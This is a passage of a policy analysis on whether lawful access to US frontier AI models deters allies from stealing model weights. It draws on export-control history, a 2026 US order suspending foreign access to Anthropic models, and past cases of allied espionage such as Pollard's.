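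To stay ahead of open-weight models, the government would have to keep stealing. Suppose it tries every four months, and each attempt has the 30% chance of success and 50% chance of exposure used in the earlier example. If the attempts are independent, it has a one in eight chance of getting through a year without exposure, and less than a 3% chance of succeeding all three times. The attempts may well not be independent, since an agent inside the company who copies one model might be able to copy the next. Even so, a government that wants a steady supply has to take a repeated risk that it could avoid if it only needed a model for a single operation.

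These estimates would change if developers stopped releasing the best open-weight models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish weights once open models become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would make stolen weights more valuable to allies by removing their closest lawful substitute.

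### What thieves have gained in the past

The best evidence on the returns to industrial espionage comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates what the spying was worth, using a database from the East German foreign intelligence service that survived the collapse of the state. An earlier version of the paper (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the data, which consist of 189,725 pieces of information that informants sent between 1970 and 1989. Each item has a date, a source and a list of keywords, which the economists used to match it to the relevant industries.

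They then calculated total factor productivity, the output that labour and capital do not explain, for each industry in both countries. They tested whether the gap with West Germany narrowed more in industries that had received more stolen information, after allowing for research spending and how far behind each industry started. Spies might have concentrated on industries that were about to grow anyway, so the economists also ran the analysis using only information from informants already in place at the start of the period. In a further test, they used the sudden loss of particular informants. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis. The stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which makes it less likely that the result reflects a general trend in West German industry.

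The published version estimates that, without the espionage, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A country at 30% of its rival's productivity, for instance, would have been at about 26%. The gains came mainly from a small number of high-quality items and were largest in industries already close to the West German frontier. In electronics, the 2017 version estimated that the productivity gap in 1989 would have been 562% without the espionage, rather than 416%.

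A frontier model's weights would be a high-quality item of this sort. The result also suggests that the allies with the strongest AI industries, such as Britain, France or South Korea, would gain the most from stealing them. But Western export controls had cut East Germany off from much of the technology it stole, and the economists note that it largely lacked other ways to acquire it, such as trade and foreign investment. The study therefore measures what theft is worth to a country without access, and an ally with hosted access would already have some of that benefit.

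East Germany's own research tended to shrink as stolen information came in. For a government that wants a national AI industry, a stolen model might similarly weaken the case for funding one.

Later evidence suggests that theft brings limited commercial gains. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, compiled 164 incidents of espionage against American firms, with China as the beneficiary in 80% of cases. The firms' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years of a successful theft, but did not fall after failed attempts. Chinese exports in the affected industries showed no net gain over ten years. However, exports are a poor measure of what a military or an intelligence agency gets from stolen technology, and the study could include only incidents that became public.

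Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, explain why a country can struggle to use stolen weapon designs. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. China today has much more information about American fighter jets, some of it from hacking, but still has difficulty matching them. Gilli and Gilli attribute this to the complexity of modern weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to build them is in the experience of engineers and the routines of large organisations rather than in any plans. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* they add that a country with stolen plans still needs long and expensive trial and error.

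Most of this argument does not apply to weights. They are the finished product rather than the plans for it, so a thief can use the model without knowing how the developer trained it. Unlike a stolen jet, weights can also be copied exactly, and the thief can run as many copies as it has chips for.

Gilli and Gilli's argument still applies to everything beyond running the model. Connecting the model to a country's radars, databases and command systems takes the sort of engineering they have in mind, and the developer's staff might do that work for a paying customer. Training a successor takes know-how that the weights do not contain. A government that also stole the training code would be closer to the position of China's aircraft engineers, who had detailed instructions but too few people who had followed them before.

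### Which forms of access close which gaps

An ally can combine arrangements, using a hosted model for ordinary work and a system under its own control for secrets. The table compares the lawful options. The "connected" and "disconnected" columns are based on the two versions of Google's on-premises product.

| What the ally wants | Hosted access | Connected instance | Disconnected licensed weights | Open-weight model |
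|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret queries | No | Yes, if the design works | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from refusals and usage rules | If the provider agrees | If the provider agrees | Partly; the licence still applies | Mostly; some licences bar military use |
| Fine-tuning on classified data | No | Possible in principle | Yes | Yes |
| Use during a war or a dispute with Washington | Unreliable | Unreliable | Yes, though perhaps in breach of contract | Yes |
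| Immunity from cut-off | No | No | In practice | Yes |
| Study of how the model works | No | No | Very limited under the licence | Yes |
| The newest models | Yes, if the ally is admitted | No | No | No; about 3 to 7 months behind |

Theft is most attractive for work that needs both secrecy and the newest model, such as breaking into a well-defended network. The United States could meet much of that need by offering close allies a connected instance of a frontier model. The instance could keep an ally's queries private and refuse fewer requests without giving the ally a readable copy of the weights.

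Hosted access would not protect an ally from a cut-off or let its engineers study the model. To offer either, the United States would have to give up much of its control, and if it guaranteed access, it could no longer deter theft by threatening to withdraw it. An ally that wants a model mainly to help with its work can get most of what it needs from lawful access. If it wants a frontier model that Washington cannot switch off, hosted access is no substitute, and the best lawful alternative is an open-weight model some months out of date.

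## Whether allies can count on continued access

The second premise of deterrence by access is that an ally expects its access to last. In the worked example, access deterred an ally that badly wanted the weights only if the ally thought continued access was at least 82% likely. Allied governments do not publish such estimates, but they can base them on how the US government has handled access since January 2025, when it first issued a general rule on exporting model weights.

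### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. The Bureau feared that such models could make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance, but it expected large benefits if trusted organisations abroad used them under secure conditions.

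According to a legal summary on LexBlog, anyone sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 calculations would need a licence, whatever the destination, and the Bureau would presume against granting one. The rule was easier on a group that Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes as the United States and 18 allied countries. Britain and Japan were in this group. Israel and Poland, which is a NATO member, were in the second tier.

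Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply but never had to, because the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the administration's approach was a reasonable short-term response to pressure from American companies that wanted foreign customers, and expected new controls on particular countries, such as Malaysia and Thailand, where smugglers were moving chips to China.

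The rescission did not deprive allies of anything they were already using, and it helped those outside the favoured group. But the 18 favoured countries lost a published rule they could have cited when asking for a model. They lost it after four months because the United States had changed presidents.

The Bureau issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it noted requires such rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The Commerce Department next restricted foreign access to AI models through a letter to one company.

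### Mythos and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos Preview. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, writes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) that foreign diplomats were frustrated because the first participants were all American. A few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). American agencies were meanwhile testing it for both cyber defence and espionage. In one government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours.

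That test gave Washington a strong reason to want the model first. Any ally with the same access could look for weaknesses in the same kinds of software, and so could anyone who broke into the ally's account.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. RUSI points out that the government would see a model before any other "trusted partner", and that a classified threshold would determine which models the arrangement covered. According to Kerry, the administration had wanted 90 days for its review but settled for 30. The order also states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

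On the same day, Anthropic announced its expansion of Mythos to more than 15 countries. Allies learned that they would get more access, but that from then on the American government would get access before they did.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic mostly kept Mythos 5 for vetted organisations, DW reported. According to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration had tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release.

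The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It directed the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would comply by shutting off both models for every customer, including Americans. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the company could not verify its users' nationality at scale. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter.

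The official justification was national security. RUSI adds that the government and Anthropic disagreed about a flaw in the model's safeguards that the government thought adversaries might exploit. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. After reviewing what it believed was the evidence, it argued that other public models already offered the same capability. The company called the episode a misunderstanding and left its older models running.

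Washington could have exempted the British and Japanese governments from the ban, but apparently chose not to. Adversaries' access would not by itself explain banning them. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Human Events that relays another organisation's reporting, said on 16 June that the administration would refuse the other G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Their leaders were meeting Trump and several AI executives in France that week, but RUSI found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

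The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*. By then, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Fable 5 returned to the public, but Mythos 5 returned only to a restricted group. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* noted that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

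How much this should worry an ally depends on what it uses the model for. A ministry that uses a model to check its software can wait 18 days. Fable 5 had been out for 179 days by 5 December, and if there was no other interruption, foreign customers had gone without it or its successors for about 10% of that time. If access is worth the same amount every day, a 10% chance of being without it still leaves theft a losing choice in both versions of the worked example. The expected loss from stealing falls from 37.5 to about 33 in the first, and from 7.5 to about 3 in the one where the ally badly wants the weights.

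An air force that plans to use the model in a war can't average over the year like this, because it needs the model on particular days. On those days its government may be quarrelling with Washington, or American officials may be especially nervous about security. The June order came without warning on a Friday evening. An ally preparing for a crisis could reasonably put its chance of uninterrupted access well below 90%, though one episode is far too little evidence to estimate how much below.

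### Who decides on foreign access

The government was already involved in other releases before the order ended. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". In July the administration cleared the models for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

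CNBC then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models, which developers had previously decided themselves (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will probably treat a request as an instruction.

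The administration finished its review framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected companies access before the public. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An allied government therefore could not look up whether it was eligible for access or how to become eligible.

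Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the request was meant to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and at first offered that model only to American organisations.

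A senior official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, Britain had little reason to know about it, because Anthropic had listed the British institute in its June statement among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

The White House reversed course in October, and developers could again share unreleased models with the institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. It concludes that the institute can no longer take its access for granted, since it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. If a White House request can override that goodwill, even an excellent relationship with Anthropic does not guarantee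 access.

An ally that wanted a new model in December 2026 needed the developer to offer it and Washington not to object. Allies were in some respects better placed than in June. The EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access to Mythos 5, British testing had resumed, and in November the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Since June, allies have generally got the best cyber models eventually, but later than American organisations and with no assurance of getting the next one. Such access is enough for an ally that mainly wants to protect its networks, but it is a poor basis for relying on a model in a conflict.

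### What allies did instead

The most visible allied response to the June order was renewed interest in sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a country controls itself. The EU's senior technology official, Henna Virkkunen, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. The British coalition that plans a sovereign frontier model includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, according to RUSI. The European Commission's package included a strategy for open-source AI tools and a proposed law on cloud computing and AI infrastructure.

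Plans this large take much longer than 18 days to prepare, so the order can't have caused them, though it gave their supporters a very good example. It is also unclear how many of the 135 projects aim to build models close to the frontier. A model built for a narrow task, such as translating government forms into Estonian, would be a poor substitute for Mythos.

A model that an ally built itself might also be subject to American control. According to LexBlog, the Diffusion Rule would have applied to certain closed models that foreign developers trained using American technology. A French company could have trained a model in France, on chips it had paid for, and still needed American permission to export the weights. That rule is gone, but most allies still depend on American chips, and a later administration could try something similar.

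Open-weight models are cheaper to adopt. RUSI expects the restrictions to push more countries towards them, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* had noted that the Diffusion Rule, which exempted published weights, would have given countries outside the favoured group a similar reason to use open models, including Chinese ones. The 2026 framework also leaves out open models, so the incentive remains.

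Allies also bargained. After the order ended, a European Commission spokesman said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, Axios reported. The EU had sent a delegation to Washington to arrange regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, though the spokesman ruled out negotiating over European law. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, asked for trusted partners to have a part in the process for controlling AI, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

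Several European governments had also just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. They signed while the order was still in force or nearly over, which suggests that they still wanted to cooperate after losing access to a model. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells to governments that want an alternative, but his description fits what the EU did.

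Some governments might prefer a guarantee from the supplier. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. But a court challenge can take months, and Anthropic switched off its models the day the letter arrived.

### How a lawful fallback affects theft

Critics of the order say this hedging hurts the United States, and commercially it probably does. Its effect on theft is more complicated. In the first version of the worked example, the weights are worth 100 and access is worth 70. If the ally also has a national or open-weight model worth 40, this fallback adds nothing while the ally has something better, but it remains available after any cut-off. The table shows what the ally gains or loses on average by attempting theft.

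| Ally's position | No fallback | Fallback worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the American model | Gains 5 | Loses 7 |
| Access to the American model | Loses 37.5 | Loses 23.5 |

For an ally without access, theft offers a small gain if it has no fallback model but a loss if it has one, because the fallback already provides some of what the stolen weights would. For an ally with access, a fallback weakens deterrence, because the ally would still have a usable model if it failed and got caught. Theft would still be a bad idea, but by a smaller margin.

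Sovereign and open-weight models therefore somewhat reduce allies' incentive to steal American models, as American access is supposed to, and they continue to do so when access fails. Washington has less reason to fear a British or European model if it only wants to prevent theft than if it wants to keep allies dependent or sell them services. But the fallback has to be good enough. An agency that wants the newest model to break into a well-defended network may get almost no value from a fallback worth 40 to the rest of the government.

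### Whether an ally turned to theft

Public accounts describe allies responding to the June order by building, buying and bargaining. Neither Kerry nor Axios mentions an allied government trying to steal the models it had lost access to, though neither was investigating that question. The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed weight theft, but its evidence ended six months before the order.

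The absence of reported thefts during those 18 days would be weak evidence of how allies respond to losing access. A government that had no spy at Anthropic on 12 June would have had trouble recruiting one by the end of the month. If it already had one, the operation probably began before the order, so it would not be evidence that losing access leads to theft. Anthropic was also working to restore the models, so the government could expect them back soon, and it still had other American models. It therefore had less reason to steal than it would after a lasting loss of access.

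Any theft might also have stayed secret. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the order tempted some ally to steal, an even chance that a tempted ally made an attempt, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard about any attempt by December. Hearing nothing by then should lower your estimate that the order tempted anyone from 50% to about 49%.

The events of June do not show that access deters theft, either. Allies may have held back because they valued their relationship with Washington, because they expected the order to end, or because they had never considered stealing a model. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct. Allies' spending on sovereign AI over several years would be better evidence of how much they trust American access, although it would not show what their intelligence agencies were doing.

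### Why Washington wants to be able to withdraw access

The American government has a serious argument for keeping the power to cut off allies' access. A developer may discover only after release that people can get round a model's safeguards, and the damage could be large if the model is good at hacking. The government could then have the provider end hosted access, but it could not recall a copy of the weights in Warsaw or Riyadh. Intruders get into allied networks too, so an adversary could reach the model through even a perfectly loyal government.

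Anthropic and the Center for American Progress, both critics of the order, object to how the administration used its power. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the directive "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". For access to deter theft, the United States must also be able to revoke it.

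Kerry counters from his own experience that each such episode leaves lasting distrust. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of international internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European governments and companies began looking for alternatives to American technology. The administration later declassified documents, added safeguards for foreigners and opened international talks, but the EU's highest court still struck down two successive agreements on transferring data to the United States.

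The comparison supports Kerry on distrust more than on its consequences. Thirteen years after Snowden, European institutions were still asking an American company for access to its best model. Allies can resent their dependence for a long time without ending it. If that happens again, they will keep using American models while trusting them less. This would weaken deterrence by access, because allies would still value access but see less connection between behaving well and keeping it.

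Whether an ally's own conduct determines its access matters more than how often Washington interrupts that access. The June order responded to a dispute about a model's safeguards, and the September request responded to worries about American systems. No ally had provoked either one or could have avoided it by behaving better. Pauly describes this assurance problem, and it would ease if Washington withdrew access only after an ally had broken known rules.

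Either of the critics' proposals would give allies earlier warning and a clearer idea of what could end their access. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Kerry would bring G7 partners and the international network of AI safety institutes into reviews of the leading models. The administration might reply that publishing its threshold would reveal to adversaries which capabilities worry it most, and that courts are too slow when a dangerous model is already in use.

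A new Commerce Department regulation would be easier to obtain than an act of Congress, but it would reassure allies less because the next president could rescind it, as Trump did with the Diffusion Rule.

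## What an ally risks by being caught

The third premise of deterrence by access is that an ally caught stealing would lose a great deal. In the worked example, an exposed ally lost its access to the model and another 40 points' worth of intelligence sharing, arms supplies and other benefits. But an ally would lose them only if American officials discovered the theft, identified the thief and decided to withdraw these benefits from a friendly government.

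### From theft to penalty

Allies can be harder to catch than adversaries because their people have ordinary reasons to be near American secrets. Israeli officers work beside American ones at US Central Command, according to Barnes and Schmitt's New York Times article *Pentagon sees growing espionage threat from Israel amid Iran talks*. An engineer from an allied ministry could visit an AI company to discuss a contract. But American intelligence watches allies too. DW's *Is Israel spying on US?* (2026) describes Pentagon documents leaked in 2023 that suggested the United States had monitored internal talks in the South Korean government, though both governments called the documents largely forged. Officials who discussed a stolen model by phone might be overheard.

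If Washington learned of an ally's theft by spying, it might hesitate to use that knowledge. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2017) argues that governments often want to reveal another state's violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. If the violator is an ally, the government would also have to admit to spying on a friend.

Investigators may know which country received the stolen material without knowing whether its leaders approved. *Spying Among Friends* (Lewthwaite, 1985) recounts that in 1954 the Dutch embassy in Washington admitted receiving secrets from Joseph Petersen, an analyst at the National Security Agency, but said it had thought the transfers were authorised. An ally can also blame a rogue unit, and Washington may accept the excuse to save the relationship. It would hardly give Russia or China the same benefit of the doubt. But an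 ally is less free than an adversary to deny everything, because refusing to help with the inquiry puts its alliance at risk.

If American officials catch an ally stealing a model, they must decide whether to tell anyone. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, draws on 13 cases in which the United States had inside knowledge of a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States hid what it knew in five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. American officials thought that they could not reverse these programmes and that news of them would lead other countries to seek the bomb. By 1969, for example, they had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and President Nixon agreed with Israel's prime minister to keep it secret. The United States shared its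 information about South Korea and Taiwan, where it expected pressure to work, though sharing could mean telling other governments in private.

A successful theft of weights would resemble the Israeli case, because Washington could never be sure that the ally had deleted every copy. If Washington announced the theft, other allies would also learn that it was possible. A failed attempt would be easier to publicise. The developer could go public on its own, but might not want to advertise a breach of its own security.

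The United States can still punish an ally in secret, for instance by sharing less intelligence. This does little to deter other allies, because they don't know about it.

The worked example put the chance of exposure at 50%. Suppose exposure harms the ally only if investigators detect the theft, attribute it to the ally's government and persuade officials to act. For the overall chance to be 50%, each step would need about an 80% chance, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. At 60% each, the overall chance falls to 22%. In the first version of the example, an ally with access would still lose about 10 points by stealing, but the ally that badly wants the weights would gain about 20 instead of losing 7.5.

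### The penalties available

American officials have plenty of legal ways to punish a theft.

| Penalty | Main legal basis | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Economic Espionage Act of 1996, 18 U.S.C. § 1831; for defence secrets, the Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 794 | The insider, foreign agents within reach, companies |
| Sanctions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 50 U.S.C. § 1701 onwards; Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, Public Law 117-336 | Named people, companies or agencies |
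| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. § 4801 onwards | Named buyers or a whole country, and American sellers |
| Expulsions | Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, Article 9 | Diplomats and intelligence officers under diplomatic cover |
| Reduced intelligence sharing | Mostly the executive's discretion | Intelligence agencies on both sides |
| Lost defence sales | Arms Export Control Act, 22 U.S.C. § 2791(e) | The ally's armed forces and American manufacturers |
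| Loss of AI access | The provider's terms, or an export-control order | Everyone in the ally's country who uses the model |

*18 U.S.C. § 1831. Economic espionage* applies to anyone who steals, copies or knowingly receives a trade secret "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit any foreign government", with no exception for allies. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. For an organisation, the U.S. Code's *Sec. 1831* (2021) sets the maximum fine at $10 million or three times the secret's value to the thief, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the thief avoided, so a state-owned company that stole a model costing $300 million to develop could be fined $900 million.

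The government that ordered the theft would probably not face trial, because foreign states are generally immune from prosecution in American courts. Accredited diplomats are generally immune too, and an intelligence officer who stays at home can't be brought to trial unless his government hands him over. The insider who copied the files would therefore be the easiest person to prosecute.

Most of the penalties that would hurt an allied government would also hurt the United States, which might get less intelligence from the ally or lose a fighter sale. The 2022 act requires the president to sanction foreigners responsible for significant trade-secret thefts that threaten American security, but lets him waive the sanctions in the national interest. He could easily justify a waiver for an ally.

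The United States sometimes sanctions companies from allied countries. In January 2026 it penalised a South Korean firm, JS Research, under a law against the spread of weapons to Iran, North Korea and Syria. ChosunBiz's *U.S. ends Korea sanctions early amid Syria policy shift* (2026) reports that Washington lifted the measures after about seven months of a planned two years. The headline suggests that they ended early because of a change in policy towards Syria, rather than leniency towards Seoul. The case did not involve theft, and the target was a company rather than the South Korean government.

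### Jonathan Pollard

Jonathan Pollard, a civilian intelligence analyst for the US Navy, offered to spy for Israel in May 1984. He worked for the Scientific Liaison Bureau (LAKAM), an Israeli intelligence service, and delivered about 800 documents and some 1,500 daily intelligence summaries. He was arrested on 21 November 1985 after failing to get into the Israeli embassy. *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case* (Richelson 2012) draws on a CIA damage assessment to describe what he passed on.

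The documents covered the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunisia, Libyan air defences, Syrian and Iraqi chemical weapons, Soviet arms shipments and Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pollard's handlers also asked for a National Security Agency manual on radio signals, which helped Israel monitor a link between the Soviet General Staff and Soviet advisers in Damascus. The CIA found that the Israelis "never expressed interest in US military activities, plans, capabilities, or equipment".

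The United States already shared intelligence with Israel but held some back. Lewthwaite explains that Washington also had close military contacts with Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and that routinely giving Israel information about Arab forces would have damaged those contacts. Israel used Pollard to get what the lawful arrangement left out. An ally with hosted access to a model could have a similar reason to want the weights.

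Pollard pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate in return for a promise that he would not get a life sentence, but in March 1987 the judge gave him one. According to Hoffman, in *CIA*, the agency's assessment attributed the life sentence to an unauthorised interview Pollard had given to The Jerusalem Post. He left prison in 2015, after 30 years, and his parole ended in 2020.

Israel faced much milder consequences. Prime Minister Shimon Peres apologised within weeks of the arrest and promised that, if the inquiry confirmed the allegations, Israel would punish those responsible and permanently dismantle the unit. His government also promised to return the documents. By 8 December 1985, when Lewthwaite's article appeared 17 days after the arrest, the Reagan administration was ready to treat Israel as a close and trusted ally again. In May 1986 Israel joined American research on missile defence,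 and in 1987 the United States named it a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes military cooperation easier.

The case did harm intelligence sharing, but partly in a way that helped Israel. Richelson notes that the intelligence Israel obtained weakened the American position in exchanges, presumably because Israel no longer needed to trade for what it already had. An ally with stolen weights would likewise have less need for the next model Washington offered.

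American resentment over Jonathan Pollard's spying for Israel lasted much longer than the diplomatic crisis. American presidents turned down Israeli requests to free him, and George Tenet threatened to resign as CIA director if the White House released him. Israel made matters worse by waiting until 1998 to acknowledge publicly that Pollard had been its agent. In 2020, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met him at the airport when he arrived in Israel. American intelligence officials, who were the angriest, have a say in what the United States shares. They may have withheld information from Israel for years, so the public record could understate what Israel lost.

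### South Korea and the reactor software

The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) describes a contractor at the department's Idaho National Laboratory who tried to fly to South Korea with the laboratory's export-controlled reactor design software. Investigators searched the contractor's work emails and chats and found that the contractor knew about the export controls and had been in touch with "a foreign government", which the report does not name. The laboratory fired the contractor, and the FBI was still investigating at the end of March 2024.

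In January 2025 the Energy Department added South Korea to its list of "sensitive" countries, whose citizens get extra scrutiny before they can visit or work with the department's laboratories. A department spokesperson confirmed the listing in March and said that no new restrictions had followed, according to The Korea Times' *Biden gov't added Korea to lowest 'sensitive country list' category* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *Is the US Sensitive Country Activation a Warning* reports that the listing took effect on 15 April and that Israel and Taiwan were also on the list.

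No American official publicly linked the listing to the Idaho case. *US designated South Korea a 'sensitive' country amid talk of nuclear weapons* (Gardner, Brunnstrom and Park, 2025) reported that the department did not explain its decision. South Korea's foreign minister attributed the listing to security problems at the department's laboratories. According to The Korea Times' *DOE's 'sensitive country' listing related to technology security review* (2025), he added that the department had not named any violation by South Korea and that, as far as he knew, the listing was "not the result of a single case". Journalists reporting his remarks also mentioned the reactor software.

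The listing has other plausible explanations. The Washington Times (2025) attributed it to growing support in South Korea for building nuclear weapons. Suspicions of South Korean spying also date back to at least 1997, when a report by congressional auditors named the country over suspected intelligence activity at the same department's laboratories (The Korea Times, 2025).

If the listing was a punishment, it was a mild one. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. labeled Seoul a nuclear proliferation risk* (2025) cites a spokesperson as saying that it does not prohibit scientific cooperation, although visits and joint work must first go through an internal review. According to the foreign minister, the department had expected to keep the list confidential, so other allies would never have heard of the penalty. In December 2026 the State Department was preparing to relax licensing for less sensitive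 defence items, a change that The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) predicted would strengthen defence ties with South Korea. But no public evidence shows that the South Korean government asked for the software. If it didn't, there was nothing to punish it for, and the case is weak evidence of how Washington treats an ally that steals.

### Israel's threat rating in 2026

In early June 2026, American newspapers and broadcasters reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had raised its rating of the spying threat from Israel from "high" to "critical", the top level. No other ally was rated as high, and some adversaries were rated lower. Officials told Barnes and Schmitt that South Korea came closest among the allies, with a rating of "high" in certain situations.

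The agency drafted its report after American defence personnel in Israel found that someone had secretly installed software on their phones to tap their communications. The report also described how Israeli military intelligence officers were caught in 2021 planting listening devices at the agency's headquarters. Other intelligence reports raised concerns that Israel was eavesdropping on Steve Witkoff, President Trump's negotiator with Iran, and on senior Pentagon officials.

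According to The Jerusalem Post, the Israeli embassy called the allegations "completely false" and said that Israel does not collect intelligence on American entities. An anonymous White House official also called the account false, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

The American officials said Israel mainly wanted to learn how Trump's position on the peace talks was changing. Access to an AI model would do little to discourage this kind of political spying, so the reports are more useful as evidence about penalties. Israel was fighting Iran alongside the United States at the time, and the two militaries were coordinating more closely than ever. Barnes and Schmitt wrote that the warning could complicate joint planning if the Pentagon decided to restrict what it shared, but they did not report that it had done so.

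Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, a German intelligence expert, told DW that he was convinced the White House had approved the leak to pressure Netanyahu. He thought cutting military aid to Israel before the November elections would be too politically risky for Trump. If he is right, the White House used the leaked rating in place of a real penalty. Few other allies have as much support in American politics, so a Gulf state caught doing the same might fare worse.

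### When threats have worked

The best evidence that allies respond to American threats comes from nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and American sanctions against nuclear programmes. After Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible, the threat deterred countries from starting programmes, though sanctions generally did not stop those already under way. The effect was strongest on countries that depended on the United States economically or for security. Countries with little to lose went ahead, so the sanctions Washington imposed mostly failed.

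The mild treatment of Israel and South Korea is weak evidence that penalties don't deter. Allies that expected a severe response may never have tried to steal anything, leaving no case to study, while governments that expected leniency would be more likely to spy and therefore to get caught. Bell et al. (2023) credit American coercion or persuasion with ending nuclear programmes in West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, so Washington has put real pressure on allies when it cared enough.

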